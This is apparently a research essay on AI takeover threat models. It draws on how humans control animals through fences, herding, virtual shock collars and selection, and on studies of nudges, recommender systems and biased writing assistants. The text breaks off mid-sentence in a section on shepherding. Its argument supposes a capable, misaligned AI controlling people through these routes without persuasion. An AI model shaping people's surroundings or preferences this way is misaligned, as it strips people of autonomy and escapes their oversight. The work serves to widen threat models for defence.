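# How humans control less intelligent animals, and what this implies for AI takeover

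## The comparison with animals and what control means

The gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once they share the world with much more intelligent machines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but whether any gorillas will be alive in a hundred years depends on what people do about logging, poaching and the pay of park rangers, and the gorillas have no say in it. Russell writes that they have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", and he does not want humans to be in the same position with machines.

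Others have used the same comparison. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke of gorillas in a 2015 radio interview, as the essayist Mike Brock recounts in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), and AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes a numbered version called the "second species argument". The comparison does not require ranking every creature on a single scale. Chimpanzees survive at human discretion even though they probably beat humans at short-term memory, for instance at recalling a string of digits, as Russell grants in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book.

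All this describes the outcome but not the method. Brock complains that the gorilla comparison illustrates helplessness, while nobody explains which abilities would give a machine that kind of power over people who may resist it. The Substack writer Oliver Kornetzke, in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* (2026), notices a similar jump from a machine that is far more intelligent than people straight to one that exterminates them. Transpolitica briefly explains that people hold off gorillas, elephants and tigers with technology (spears, tranquiliser guns, enclosures), numbers and cunning. This accounts for how people defend themselves against animals, but it explains much less well how one farmer gets milk from two hundred cows every morning, or why the cows walk to the milking parlour by themselves.

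The comparison also depends on the animal, since humans treat dogs, horses, cattle and gorillas quite differently. The Chinese writer Deng Siyuan discusses several animals in Huxiu's *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* ("Is AI domesticating people the next episode of people domesticating dogs?", 2026). The essay begins with a popular online post claiming that dogs met their own superintelligence some twenty thousand years ago and did well out of it: there are now about a billion of them, mostly happy, and hardly any have to work. Deng contrasts dogs with horses. The United States had 26 million working horses in 1915 and 3 million in 1960, after machines had taken over their jobs. Matthew Lowenstein's working paper *The Obsolescence of the Horse* also reasons from horses, and concludes that neither trade with superintelligent AI nor competition among several such systems is likely to protect people. The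 lawyer and typographer Matthew Butterick, in *Domination*, fears ending up as a domesticated animal in an AI's pasture.

### Takeover, threat models and persuasion

AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power over humanity's future and people cannot take it back. The AI systems themselves must hold the power, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the risk in the same way. A general who seizes a country with the help of AI is a different danger. The usual worry is about misaligned systems, which act towards goals at odds with human interests and could therefore achieve those goals better in a world they fully controlled.

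The condition that people cannot take the power back is not universal. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares published definitions of "loss of control", a closely related phrase, and finds that they vary on whether people could regain what they lost. The comparison yields no common definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from accident analysis to AI, separates a quick, overt takeover from a slow accumulation of threats and weaknesses that lasts until some event triggers the loss of control. The definition of takeover given above allows for both. The same paper lists "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control the people who used to control it. Of all the versions in use, this is the closest to the comparison with animals.

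*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises three forms of takeover from work by the philosopher Adam Bales, not all of which require AI systems to give people orders. Under domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. Under incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get the things they want. Under disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Among animals, a horse with a rider on its back is dominated, a heron whose marsh a farmer has drained is incapacitated, and gorillas, whose future depends mainly on what humans do, are disenfranchised.

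A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with which capabilities. The term comes from computer security. A bank that worries about strangers with stolen passwords will buy defences that do little against a cashier who has every right to log in. Threat models for AI also affect what people look for, and they differ a good deal in what they cover. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) took eight properties from published threat models, including persuasion, strategic deception and autonomous replication (an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without help), and judged how good the evidence for each was in 19 studies. They examined only cases in which an AI system actively works against human oversight. That is a reasonable choice for a single study, but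 it leaves out what they call passive loss of control, where people hand important decisions to AI under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions grow too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by giving them reasons or information that they evaluate. Telling a driver that the bridge ahead is down is persuasion, even if the claim is false, provided the driver weighs it before turning round. Blocking the road with a lorry is not persuasion, although it also makes the driver turn round. This definition is narrower than "communication", and the difference matters with animals because people communicate with them constantly. A dog that sits on command is responding to a signal as it was trained to, without having been given a reason to sit.

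### What people do with animals

Four practices come up again and again in the comparison.

Domestication is the evolution of a population in an environment made by another species, though biologists dispute the exact definition. Wolves became dogs this way over many generations, because the animals that could live with people and were useful to them had more offspring than the rest.

A shepherd and one dog can herd several hundred sheep, because sheep bunch up and move away from whatever alarms them.

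Husbandry is the daily keeping of animals for food, fibre, work or company. A dairy farmer decides what the cows eat, which bull fathers the calves and when each cow leaves the herd.

Pest control means removing unwanted animals or reducing their numbers, by using poison, traps and predators or by cutting off food and shelter. The people who do it have no use for anything the animals do, and mostly care how many of them there are.

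### Taking over a horse

It is harder than it looks to say what these practices have in common. Katja Grace, who researches the long-run effects of AI, takes an unusual approach to the question in her essay *Total horse takeover*. She considers what it would mean to take over the world, starting with the more tractable case of taking over a horse.

Grace points out that no rider should want to decide everything a horse does, down to each movement, though it is natural to think that taking over a horse means doing so. A rider who had to command every muscle would soon make the horse fall. If the rider also had to command the processes in its cells, the horse would die, and if the commands extended to its atoms, its body would fall apart. The rider lacks the necessary information, such as where each part of the horse's body is and how hard each hoof is pressing on the ground. The rider also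 lacks the computing capacity to turn that information, together with a wish to go faster, into the right pull on several hundred muscles. The horse has both. Grace tentatively concludes that, in general, having more levers (points at which one can change what something does) is good for you only so far as you have the information and computing capacity to know which way to push them.

Ordinary riding works differently. Suppose the rider wants to get to London. The horse doesn't understand maps, so the rider plans the route and gives the horse smaller tasks, such as turning left or going straight. The horse manages its own footing, balance and breathing, and avoids holes. Occasionally the rider also intervenes in the details, to avoid some chickens or let another horse pass, and the horse adjusts its footing and heart rate to suit. The rider leaves most of what the horse does unchanged and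 alters a few things that the horse can adapt to.

Control is the ability to adjust the behavior of another being or group to serve one's own goals, while that being or group handles the details itself.

On this account, the horse's abilities limit how much control the rider can have. The horse can carry out a decision to change direction, but it cannot sustain a decision that it should have holes in its legs, because it will bleed. It cannot ride a horse-sized bicycle, and if someone lifts one of its feet high in the air, it will put the foot down again. Grace infers that the total amount of control is not fixed. If the horse learned to ride the bicycle and let the rider use that skill, the rider would gain control without anyone losing any.

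It is hard to say what it means to "support" a change. A rider who urges a horse to go faster wants it to replace the oxygen it burns, but doesn't want it to find a treadmill and cancel out the extra speed. Both responses compensate for an effect of the rider's command, and to tell the wanted kind from the unwanted kind in every case, a horse would have to know what the rider was trying to achieve. Real horses don't know this, but they happen to be built so that they nearly always compensate in the way the rider wants. Grace remarks that otherwise people would ride some other animal. Control without persuasion therefore depends on a fit between what the controlled animal does anyway and what the controller wants from it.

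Chin and colleagues define control differently, and the two definitions are easy to confuse. They observe that writers on loss of control seldom explain what control is, and propose that it is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition doesn't include power over another being. Their example is a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry. Control in this sense requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way ("requisite variety", a term from cybernetics). Grace's rider who commands the horse's every muscle fails at sensing and deciding, whereas the ordinary rider gets to London because the horse does most of both.

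The definitions differ when humans lose control and no AI gains it. Chin and colleagues stress that this can happen, since enough disruption would cause it. If AI systems accidentally wrecked the food supply, the disaster would be a loss of control in the sense of Chin and colleagues, but it would not be a takeover, because no AI would have acquired control in Grace's sense.

To decide whether one party has taken something over, Grace looks at who gets new avenues of control as they appear. Taking over can't require having all the control, because there are always things nobody can adjust; Grace's example is the shape of the horse's mitochondria. Having all the control that anyone has is a clearer standard, but it describes a single moment. If new avenues of control go automatically to whoever already had control, that party has taken over. If they are distributed more or less at random,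 or the horse learns a skill and keeps it for itself, the first party's share shrinks over time and "taken over" seems the wrong phrase. If the world at large works like that, Grace is inclined to say that nobody can take it over.

The case of gorillas meets this test. Tranquiliser guns, radio collars and vaccines each gave people, but not gorillas, a new way to change how gorillas live.

### Harm, death, influence and ownership

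Control in this sense is easy to confuse with harm and killing, which often accompany it. A driver who hits a deer harms it and changes the rest of its life, but doesn't control it, because the change serves nothing the driver wanted. Killing an animal doesn't control it either, because its behaviour ends and nothing remains to handle the details. Killing some animals can still be part of controlling a group, as when hunters shoot a few deer in a valley and the others learn to stay out of the young trees.

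Influence is a much broader category than control. A walker who startles a flock of birds influences all of them, as does a motorway whose noise drives them from a wood. But the walker did not intend to move the birds and could not send them to a particular tree. Ownership is a legal relation, and it is also distinct from control. People can own an animal without controlling it, such as a horse that nobody can ride, or control animals without owning them, as a hired shepherd does with someone else's sheep.

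These distinctions affect what we should fear from AI. An AI system could harm many people, or influence nearly everyone, without being able to steer what they do towards any goal. It could also control a good deal without owning anything.

### Horse, herd, gorilla and rat

The ridden horse fits the definition comfortably, as it should, having supplied it. The other cases take more thought.

Cattle in a fenced field spend most of the day without the farmer present. They decide where to graze, when to lie down and which of them gives way at the trough. But the farmer has set the limits on these decisions, and can move the whole herd to fresh grass by opening a gate, without touching an animal. This counts as control because what matters is the ability to make the adjustment, which the farmer has even while asleep. The control is coarse, since the farmer chooses the field but has very little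 say over which cow leads the way into it.

Gorillas in a reserve are a harder case. People have decisive power over the gorillas' future, since they can move the boundary, admit tourists, treat sick animals or stop paying the rangers. Chin and colleagues say that control always depends on who has it and at what level. Here, people control the gorillas' range and, within limits, their numbers, but very little of their daily behaviour, which a well-run reserve hardly tries to direct. The animal that gave the gorilla problem its name is therefore a weak example of control over behaviour and a very strong one of decisive power over a species' future. These need to be kept separate, because the routes of control are ways of gaining control over behaviour, while a takeover consists in having decisive power over a species' future.

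Rats in a city are nearly the opposite case from horses. The gap in intelligence between people and rats is at least as wide as the one between people and horses, and people harm and influence rats on an enormous scale. People may well control the rats in a single building by sealing holes and removing food, but it is doubtful that they control the rats across a whole city. The authorities would like to set the number of rats but can seldom do more than reduce it temporarily. Grace briefly asks whether a virus that people cannot stop from spreading counts as a "someone" with a share of the control. Whether or not rats count in that way, a large advantage in intelligence and the freedom to use poison are not enough to give people control over them.

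### The five routes and the argument

One reader of *Total horse takeover* objected that the meaning of "take over" is fuzzy and depends on context. It could mean setting the horse's direction and speed, deciding whether to feed or starve it, or locking it in a barn so that nobody can ride it. The objection is fair, and the examples are useful because each involves a different method of control. A rider gives cues that the horse predictably responds to, the person with the feed controls something the horse needs, and a barn confines the horse whatever it wants. Breeding and killing are two more methods. In this report, a route of control is any one of these five.

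- Environment design is arranging surroundings so that the wanted behaviour is the easiest or the only one available. The fence and the barn are examples.
- Steering is moving an individual or a group by triggering reactions that one can predict, as a sheepdog does.
- Dependency is a state in which an individual, institution or population cannot sustain itself without what another provides. Whoever provides it can then attach conditions.
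- Selection is deciding, on purpose or not, which individuals or traits persist and multiply. It works across generations, and no single animal need notice anything.
- Suppression is reducing or removing a population, as in pest control.

Most real cases mix these routes. A sheep farmer uses fences, a dog and winter feed, chooses which rams breed, and has a lorry to take sheep to the slaughterhouse. Taking any one of these away would make the others harder to use. None of the routes requires the animal to evaluate a reason.

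Writers on AI sometimes mention one or two of these routes in passing. Kornetzke lists things a superintelligence could do instead of exterminating people, including making itself indispensable and arranging circumstances so that its interests and people's no longer conflict. Butterick expects that a dominating AI would find it simplest to use people as its instruments, and that it would give them good things to lower their resistance. Combining these remarks with what farmers and rat-catchers do gives the following argument.

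1. Humans control many animals, and do so mainly without persuasion.
2. Greater intelligence is what makes this possible.
3. People are open to the same routes of control.
4. A capable AI could be in a position to use these routes on people, and could have reason to do so.
5. Therefore an AI takeover could come by these routes, and a threat model that considers only force or persuasion would miss it.

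"Mainly" in premise 1 allows for the signals that pass between a rider and a horse, which are a kind of communication. Premise 2 could mean that intelligence is sufficient for control or only that it is necessary, and the rats already show that the difference matters. Premise 3 means only that arranged surroundings, predictable reactions, dependence, selection and suppression can work on people well enough to matter, not that people are as easy to control as sheep.

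Premise 4 combines two claims that need separate evidence. An AI system is in a position to use a route when it can influence something that people's behaviour depends on, such as what they see, what they can buy or who gets hired. It has reason to use the route when it pursues a goal and people's behaviour affects that goal. "Capable" can include AI far below superintelligence, since Chin and colleagues hold that such AI can take away some of people's control, as they define it.

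The conclusion is that AI could take over by these routes, and that a threat model that omits them is incomplete. It includes no estimate of how probable such a takeover is. Someone might think it very unlikely and still agree that the threat model should cover it, much as a bank can trust its cashiers and still want to know what a dishonest one could do.

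## Control through the design of surroundings

Once a farmer has built a fence, it takes almost no effort to use. It works at night and in the rain, and on every animal in the field at once. The farmer needs to know what a cow can do and, roughly, what she prefers, but doesn't have to predict what any particular cow will do next.

Fences remove options, but much farm design is gentler and only changes how easy or rewarding each option is. Cattle on dry rangeland seldom graze far from water, so a rancher can get them to eat the grass on a distant slope by putting a trough there, without having to drive them up the hill. In barns with milking robots, cows come to be milked several times a day without anyone fetching them. They do this mostly because the robot dispenses concentrated feed while it milks and, in some barns, because one-way gates lead them past the robot on the way from their beds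 to the main feed.

Farmers also use light to control poultry. Hens lay when the days are long and slow down or stop as autumn comes, so egg farmers keep the lamps on for around fourteen to sixteen hours a day and get eggs all winter. Farmers who raise chickens for meat often keep the sheds dim, because the birds move about less and peck each other less in low light. Surroundings can evidently control an animal without influencing anything like a decision. A cow chooses, at least in some sense, to walk to the trough, but lamplight makes a hen lay by acting on her hormones.

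The most carefully worked-out example is the handling chute, the narrow passage through which cattle walk to a vet, a truck or a slaughterhouse. The animal scientist Temple Grandin based her designs on what cattle see and what makes them stop, beginning with papers such as *Observations of Cattle Behavior Applied to the Design of Cattle-Handling Facilities* (1980). Cattle can see almost all the way round. They balk at shadows, drains, a dangling chain or a coat on a rail, and at people standing ahead of them. Her chutes therefore have solid sides to hide the people and machinery outside, and they curve so that each animal sees the one in front going round a bend but can't see what is at the end. The curve also suits the tendency of cattle to circle back towards where they came from. If the curve starts too sharply, the entrance looks like a dead end and the cattle refuse to go in.

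A handler with a good chute needs the electric prod much less. The chute works without the cattle understanding it, provided its designer knows a lot about cattle. This kind of control is also rather fragile, since a single coat left by the chute can stop the whole line.

### Virtual fencing

A virtual fence is a line that a farmer draws on a map in an app. Each animal wears a GPS collar that compares its position with the line. *Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy* (Pinto, Bodt and colleagues, 2026) describes how one commercial system, eShepherd, handles an animal that comes too close to the line. The collar sounds a rising tone for two and a half seconds. If the animal turns its head away, the tone stops. If it keeps going, the collar gives it an electric pulse of 800 volts for less than a second. If three tone-and-pulse pairs in a row fail to turn the animal, the system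 counts it as escaped, stops the cues and alerts the farmer. The cues resume once the animal is back inside.

An untrained cow has to learn that a pulse follows the tone, and then that turning round prevents the pulse. Psychologists call this avoidance learning, in which an animal picks up a habit because it prevents something unpleasant. Collars from the Norwegian company Nofence make the early lessons easier by starting in a teaching mode (Perea, Macon and colleagues, 2026, *Differential response of Angus-Hereford and Rarámuri Criollo cattle*). At first the tone ends as soon as the animal stops or turns slightly. After twenty successes, it ends only when the animal has retreated about two metres.

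The shock seems essential, even though a trained animal rarely feels it. According to *Some attributes of pasture-based systems as they relate to dairy cow welfare*, unpleasant sounds without a shock appear ineffective, and so do reward-based methods.

Animals learn to respond to the collar's warning tone more than they learn where the boundary is. In *Controlling Within-Field Sheep Movement Using Virtual Fencing*, a small group of sheep stayed out of the top of their paddock for three days, but took only thirty minutes to cross the old line once the researchers removed the virtual fence. A farmer can therefore move the boundary by redrawing it. When researchers repeatedly moved the line for heifers in *Tech-Savvy Beef Cattle?*, the share of warnings that needed no pulse rose from 67% at the first position to 86% at the third. A farmer can also use collars to bring animals in. Farmonline's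 *Tasmanian virtual fencing study finds cows learn system quickly* reports that some cows on a research farm in Tasmania were walking to the dairy by themselves after four days with another brand of collar.

### How many warnings still end in a shock

The best-known figure comes from Campbell, Lea and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Fencing Is Comparable to Electric Tape Fencing for Cattle Behavior*. They kept 64 young Angus steers in eight Australian paddocks for four weeks, half behind electric tape and half behind a virtual line. Among the 32 virtually fenced steers, an average of 71.51% of cues were a tone alone, and the other 28.49% ended in a pulse. Every steer learned to turn at the tone alone, first doing so after an average of two or three tone-and-pulse pairs. The share of cues that ended in a pulse varied a lot between groups. In one paddock it was about half during the first week.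 In another it was down to about one in nine by the third week, then rose in the fourth, possibly because the steers had become keener to reach fresh grass.

All four researchers worked for CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, which had licensed the underlying technology to the collar's manufacturer, Agersens. Agersens gave technical support but had no part in the study design or analysis. CSIRO still had an interest in the product doing well, though the trial had a proper comparison group.

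McCormick and Stokes (2023) give a higher figure, 39.8%, in *Stakeholder Challenges and Opportunities of GPS Shock Collars to Achieve Optimum Welfare*, a British study that is much more critical of the collars. They attribute it to an experiment with mob-grazed dairy cows, which graze close together on small strips of pasture, and say these cows received between 1 and 6.5 shocks a day. That range matches the trial by Lomax, Colusso and Clark (2019), in *Does Virtual Fencing Work for Grazing Dairy Cattle?*, but the percentage doesn't. Their 12 cows received a shock after 29% of tones on the first day, 20% over the first three days and 12% over the next three. Langworthy, Verdon and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual fencing technology to intensively graze lactating dairy cattle I*, found an average of 18% in a herd of 30 lactating cows, in work funded by the Australian Department of Agriculture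 and several livestock industry bodies. So 39.8% is probably too high to be typical for dairy cows.

The figure is plausible, though, because the much larger German trial had a similar result. Pinto and colleagues followed 171 beef cattle for 12 days, during which the collars sounded 3,817 tones and gave 1,544 pulses, so 40% of warnings ended in a shock. The cattle heeded 50% of tones on the first day and 83% on the last. The system was on only in daylight, which may have slowed the learning.

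The trial's most useful findings concern differences between animals. Cattle under 13 months heeded about 80% of tones in the first days, while adults over two years old heeded about 45%. By the final phase, the adults had risen to 90% and the young cattle had fallen to 70%. Differences between individuals, regardless of age or breed, accounted for 39% of the variation in daily success. One animal heard 101 tones and received 11 pulses, and four never triggered their collars. Animals that received more pulses in the first two days did not learn faster afterwards. Salers cattle received about twice as many pulses a day as Angus (0.79 against 0.40), but the trial included only 46 Salers to 125 Angus, and the researchers suspect that individual differences matter more than breed.

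Perea and colleagues compared equal numbers of two breeds and found a clearer difference. They put 30 Angus-Hereford cows and 30 Rarámuri Criollo, a heritage type from northern Mexico, in pens with hay at both ends, and used the virtual fence to close one end at a time. The Angus-Hereford cows received more pulses per warning throughout. One of them received fifteen pulses on the first day the fence was active. Overall, the cows spent 97% of the time in the permitted area, although it helped that there was always hay there.

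Shocks become rare with longer practice. In *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake*, a 2025 trial with 32 dairy cows, the cows heeded 66% of tones during training and 93% to 98% in the fourth week after training.

### Compliance and where it fails

Farmers mostly want to know whether the animals stay put, and the figures for that look much better. A year-long trial at Oklahoma State University found 99% compliance in sheep and 96% in cattle. *Virtual fencing delivers 99pc sheep, 96pc cattle compliance in US grazing trial* (Nason, 2026) reports these figures from a field-day talk by Megan Weil, a master's student. The researchers had expected the sheep to do worse. Weil attributed the remaining failures to stubborn individuals, loose collars, faulty technology and operator error.

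The compliance figures come from the positions that the collars record. An animal that is on the right side 96% of the time is on the wrong side for nearly an hour a day. Whether that matters depends on what is on the wrong side. In *Can Virtual Fence Make Better Grazing Management Easier?*, Drewnoski and Xiong (2026) report compliance of between 98.5% and 99.96% from three studies at the University of Nebraska. In one of these studies, cattle heeded about 96% of tones. All of the pastures also had a physical outer fence, and Drewnoski and Xiong advise against a virtual boundary wherever a brief crossing could be dangerous.

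Some animals can also fare badly in a herd that is well contained. The cows that Lomax and colleagues studied spent 99% of their time inside the virtual line, but one received more than six pulses a day while several received about one. A farm manager told McCormick and Stokes about a cow called Peanut, who had received 63 warnings and 3 shocks when most of the herd had received 34 and 1. McCormick and Stokes interviewed only eight people, so their study is more a collection of experiences than a survey. Their main objection is that a virtual boundary is invisible and shifts with the satellite signal, so cattle have more trouble predicting it than a wire. Campbell and colleagues, however, found no overall difference in stress hormones between steers kept in by a virtual line and those kept in by electric tape, and daily lying time differed by less than twenty minutes.

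A virtual fence failed one night in a trial with sheep. In *Automated Virtual Fencing Can Effectively Contain Sheep*, Campbell, Belson and colleagues (2023) adapted cattle devices for ten ewes on a farm in South Australia and closed off nearly half of a small paddock. At about one in the morning on the third night, the whole flock ran through the line within a few minutes, perhaps because something had frightened them. They stayed in the closed-off area for about eight hours, until people walked them back. The system should have herded them back, and each sheep received an average of 137 tones and 18 electric pulses during that time. The researchers can't tell whether the sheep didn't know how to return or preferred to sleep there.

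About 87% of the tones that night had no pulse after them, compared with 82% over the rest of the trial. By the usual measure of learning, then, the sheep did better than usual on the night that the fence failed. The measure counts tones and pulses, and a sheep that stands still on the wrong side of the line, or walks back towards the right one, gets no pulse. Over the whole trial the flock was inside for 92.2% of the time, which also gives little hint of what had happened. (Some of the pulses may not have reached the skin, so the sheep's obedience is hard to judge in any case.)

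Sheep dislike being alone, so one that crosses a virtual fence can draw the rest after it. The same habit can also help a farmer contain a group without putting a collar on every animal. The researchers describe an earlier experiment with nine sheep, in which a virtual fence held the whole group when two-thirds of them wore collars but failed when only a third did. It is less clear whether experienced cattle help new ones learn to use a virtual fence. Simonsen, Husted and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Social Facilitation and Introduction Methods for Cattle*, looked for this effect in three small Danish herds, using data that Nofence collected, but the herds differed in too many other ways for them to tell.

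Hunger is the other common reason that cattle ignore the boundary. In *The Effect of a Restricted Feed Ration on Dairy Cow Response*, only the cows on short rations crossed the line to reach feed, though they too stopped in later tests. In the German trial, the share of tones that the cattle heeded dropped to 56% when someone accidentally put a feeding site near the boundary. The farm manager with the cow called Peanut keeps water and shade well inside the line, so his cattle never need to go near it. A mild shock seems to control cattle well when they already have most of what they want, but much less well when something they want is across the line.

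### Choice architecture

Choice architecture is how someone presents options to a person choosing between them, including which options appear, in what order, and what happens if the person does nothing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their book *Nudge* (2008). A canteen that puts fruit at eye level uses choice architecture, and so does an employer who enrols new staff in a pension unless they object. Both resemble moving the water trough, and neither is persuasion as defined earlier, because neither gives anyone a reason to eat fruit or save money.

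The effects on people are real but often small. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, in *RCTs to Scale* (2022), compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two "nudge units" that work with government bodies in the United States, covering 23 million people. Nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journals, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, which included the ones that didn't work. The units mostly changed letters and reminders and seldom changed a default, which tends to have more effect. A fence that moved only one or two cows in a hundred would be of little use to a farmer, but a government that wants slightly more people to pay their taxes on time may be satisfied with an effect of that size, because it cares about the total and a letter costs almost nothing.

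Software now does much of this arranging. A recommender system is the program that fills a social media feed or the front page of a video site. It typically picks hundreds of candidates from millions, estimates how likely the user is to click, watch or reply to each, and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. A search engine ranks results in a similar way, using the user's query. AI assistants often narrow the choice further. Someone who asks one for a hotel may get three names and never learn about the other options.

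The order in which information appears can be enough to change people's preferences. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson had 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India look up candidates on a mock search engine. Every participant had access to all the results, but the researchers ranked them in favour of one candidate or another. Biased rankings shifted the voters' preferences by 20% or more, and many participants did not notice the bias. The effect is presumably smaller in a real campaign, where voters have many other sources.

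### Do recommenders change what people want?

A recommender scored on long-term engagement can do well either by learning what a user likes or by changing the user into someone who is easier to keep engaged. Micah Carroll and colleagues examined the second possibility in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model to predict how a given recommender would shift users' preferences, so that a company could estimate the shift before deploying it. They then penalised the recommender if it moved preferences too far from where they would have been under recommenders that the researchers considered safe. In their simulations, systems that optimised engagement did shift preferences, and the penalty reduced this while keeping much of the engagement.

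All of the paper's users were simulated, so the results don't show how far real people's tastes move. They are still relevant to whether an AI system would have reason to use this method. It would have a reason, even if no designer wanted the shift, as long as its score depended on what people do later and what they see now affected that behavior.

Experiments on real platforms have since given mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The study included 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw quite different posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The study needed Meta's cooperation,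 though the academic researchers took no pay from the company.

Two later experiments on X did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign, without the platform's help. Showing fewer posts hostile to the other party made people feel about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and showing more had the opposite effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, reports a seven-week experiment with nearly 5,000 users. Moving people from the time-ordered feed to the algorithmic one shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but the reverse move had no comparable effect.

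This asymmetry may explain why the Meta experiment found so little. X's algorithmic feed had led people to follow new accounts, many of them belonging to conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off would miss this effect. The sheep that went back across the old line after thirty minutes are a poor model for it, because people on X kept the changes the feed had made to their surroundings.

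### Opinionated writing assistants

A writing assistant can influence people more directly, because it suggests words while they are still deciding what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Based on ratings by 500 independent judges, people who had suggestions were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as those who wrote alone. Their answers in a survey afterwards also moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them hadn't noticed that the assistant favoured a side.

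A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), helps to separate two possible explanations. People may have accepted the suggestions just to save effort, or the suggestions may have contained good arguments, in which case the experiment belongs under persuasion. In two experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects including standardised tests and the death penalty, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. Some participants instead read similar suggestions as plain text, and their attitudes shifted less than those of people who wrote with the assistant. So the information in the suggestions explains part of the shift, but something about writing with them adds to it. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not remove the effect.

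These experiments were short. The researchers chose the slant and measured attitudes soon after a single piece of writing, so the results don't show that any commercial assistant pushes its users in a particular direction, or that a change of this size would last a month. But the results make it hard to argue that people are safe from this kind of influence because they can think about what they read.

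### When people can leave

The obvious objection to comparing people with cattle is that people can stop using a platform, check one source against another, and pass laws about how platforms operate. These abilities, which cattle lack, must make a large difference. The cattle in the Nebraska trials also had a real fence behind the virtual one, whereas a person who is tired of a feed can close it.

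How much protection this gives depends on how easy it is to leave. Trying a different search engine takes a minute, and turning off a writing assistant takes less. Comparing sources is also easy, but people won't bother unless they suspect something is wrong, and most people in the writing experiments didn't. A cow hears a tone when she reaches the boundary, but people get no such warning when an answer leaves out a hotel.

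Leaving a social network is harder, because the people one wants to reach are still there. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was about $59 if everyone else stayed, but the students would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Many of them would have preferred that everyone leave but didn't want to leave alone, so their choice, like that of the sheep, depended on what the rest of the group did.

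Regulation can make exit easier. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The rule is sensible, but the experiment on X suggests that turning an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects on which accounts someone follows. Regulators also need to be able to see the problem, and the sheep trial is a reason to be wary of judging a system by the averages it reports on itself.

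Leaving a system is even harder when someone else has chosen it. An employee can't easily refuse the software that assigns shifts, and a job applicant can't opt out of the program that sorts applications. Competition also helps less if many products run on the same few AI models. A person who is unhappy with one assistant may switch to another brand and get the same hotel recommendations in the same order because both use the same model.

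## Steering groups by their predictable reactions

To steer animals, a handler or dog has to be there to watch how they react and adjust from moment to moment, whereas a fence works while the farmer is asleep. But steering doesn't require building anything, and a good dog can bring a flock across open country to one gate today and a different gate tomorrow.

### Flight zone and point of balance

The flight zone is the space around an animal that a person can't enter without the animal moving away. Grandin explains in *Understanding Flight Zone and Point of Balance for Low Stress Handling* that its size depends on how tame and calm the animal is. It is also larger when the person approaches head-on. A handler who works at the edge of the zone can get a cow to walk away quietly, and can stop her by stepping back. If the handler goes in too deep, the cow may bolt, or turn around and run past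 the handler. Excited cattle take 20 to 30 minutes to calm down.

An animal moves forward if the handler is behind its point of balance, which is usually at the shoulder, and backs up if the handler is in front of it. A handler can therefore move a line of cattle forward through a narrow chute by walking alongside them in the opposite direction, because each animal steps forward as the handler passes its shoulder. On open pasture the point is less fixed, and a cow will often move off when the handler is only just past her eye.

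A herd has its own flight zone and point of balance. The handler steps into the flight zone to get the herd moving and steps out once it is going the right way, because constant pressure may make the animals run. Grandin advises against chasing stragglers, since the herd's movement will draw them back.

None of this requires telling the animals anything. *Linguistic and Material Ways of Communicating with Cows*, a study of dairy farms, describes one where workers move cows to the milking parlour in groups of fifty, three times a day, using the animals' flight zone and point of balance. The owner had told the workers not to talk to the cows while moving them.

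The method only works if the animals are at least slightly afraid. A cow that has had plenty of pleasant contact with people has almost no flight zone, while one unfamiliar with people may keep several metres away. Completely tame animals don't move off, so Grandin recommends leading them instead.

### How one dog moves a flock

A dog that can frighten one sheep into moving still has to keep the rest together. In *Solving the shepherding problem*, Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014) worked out a simple procedure that does this in a computer simulation, then compared it with a real dog's behaviour.

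The simulated sheep graze until the dog comes within 65 metres. Each sheep then chooses a direction by adding up several pulls of different strengths:

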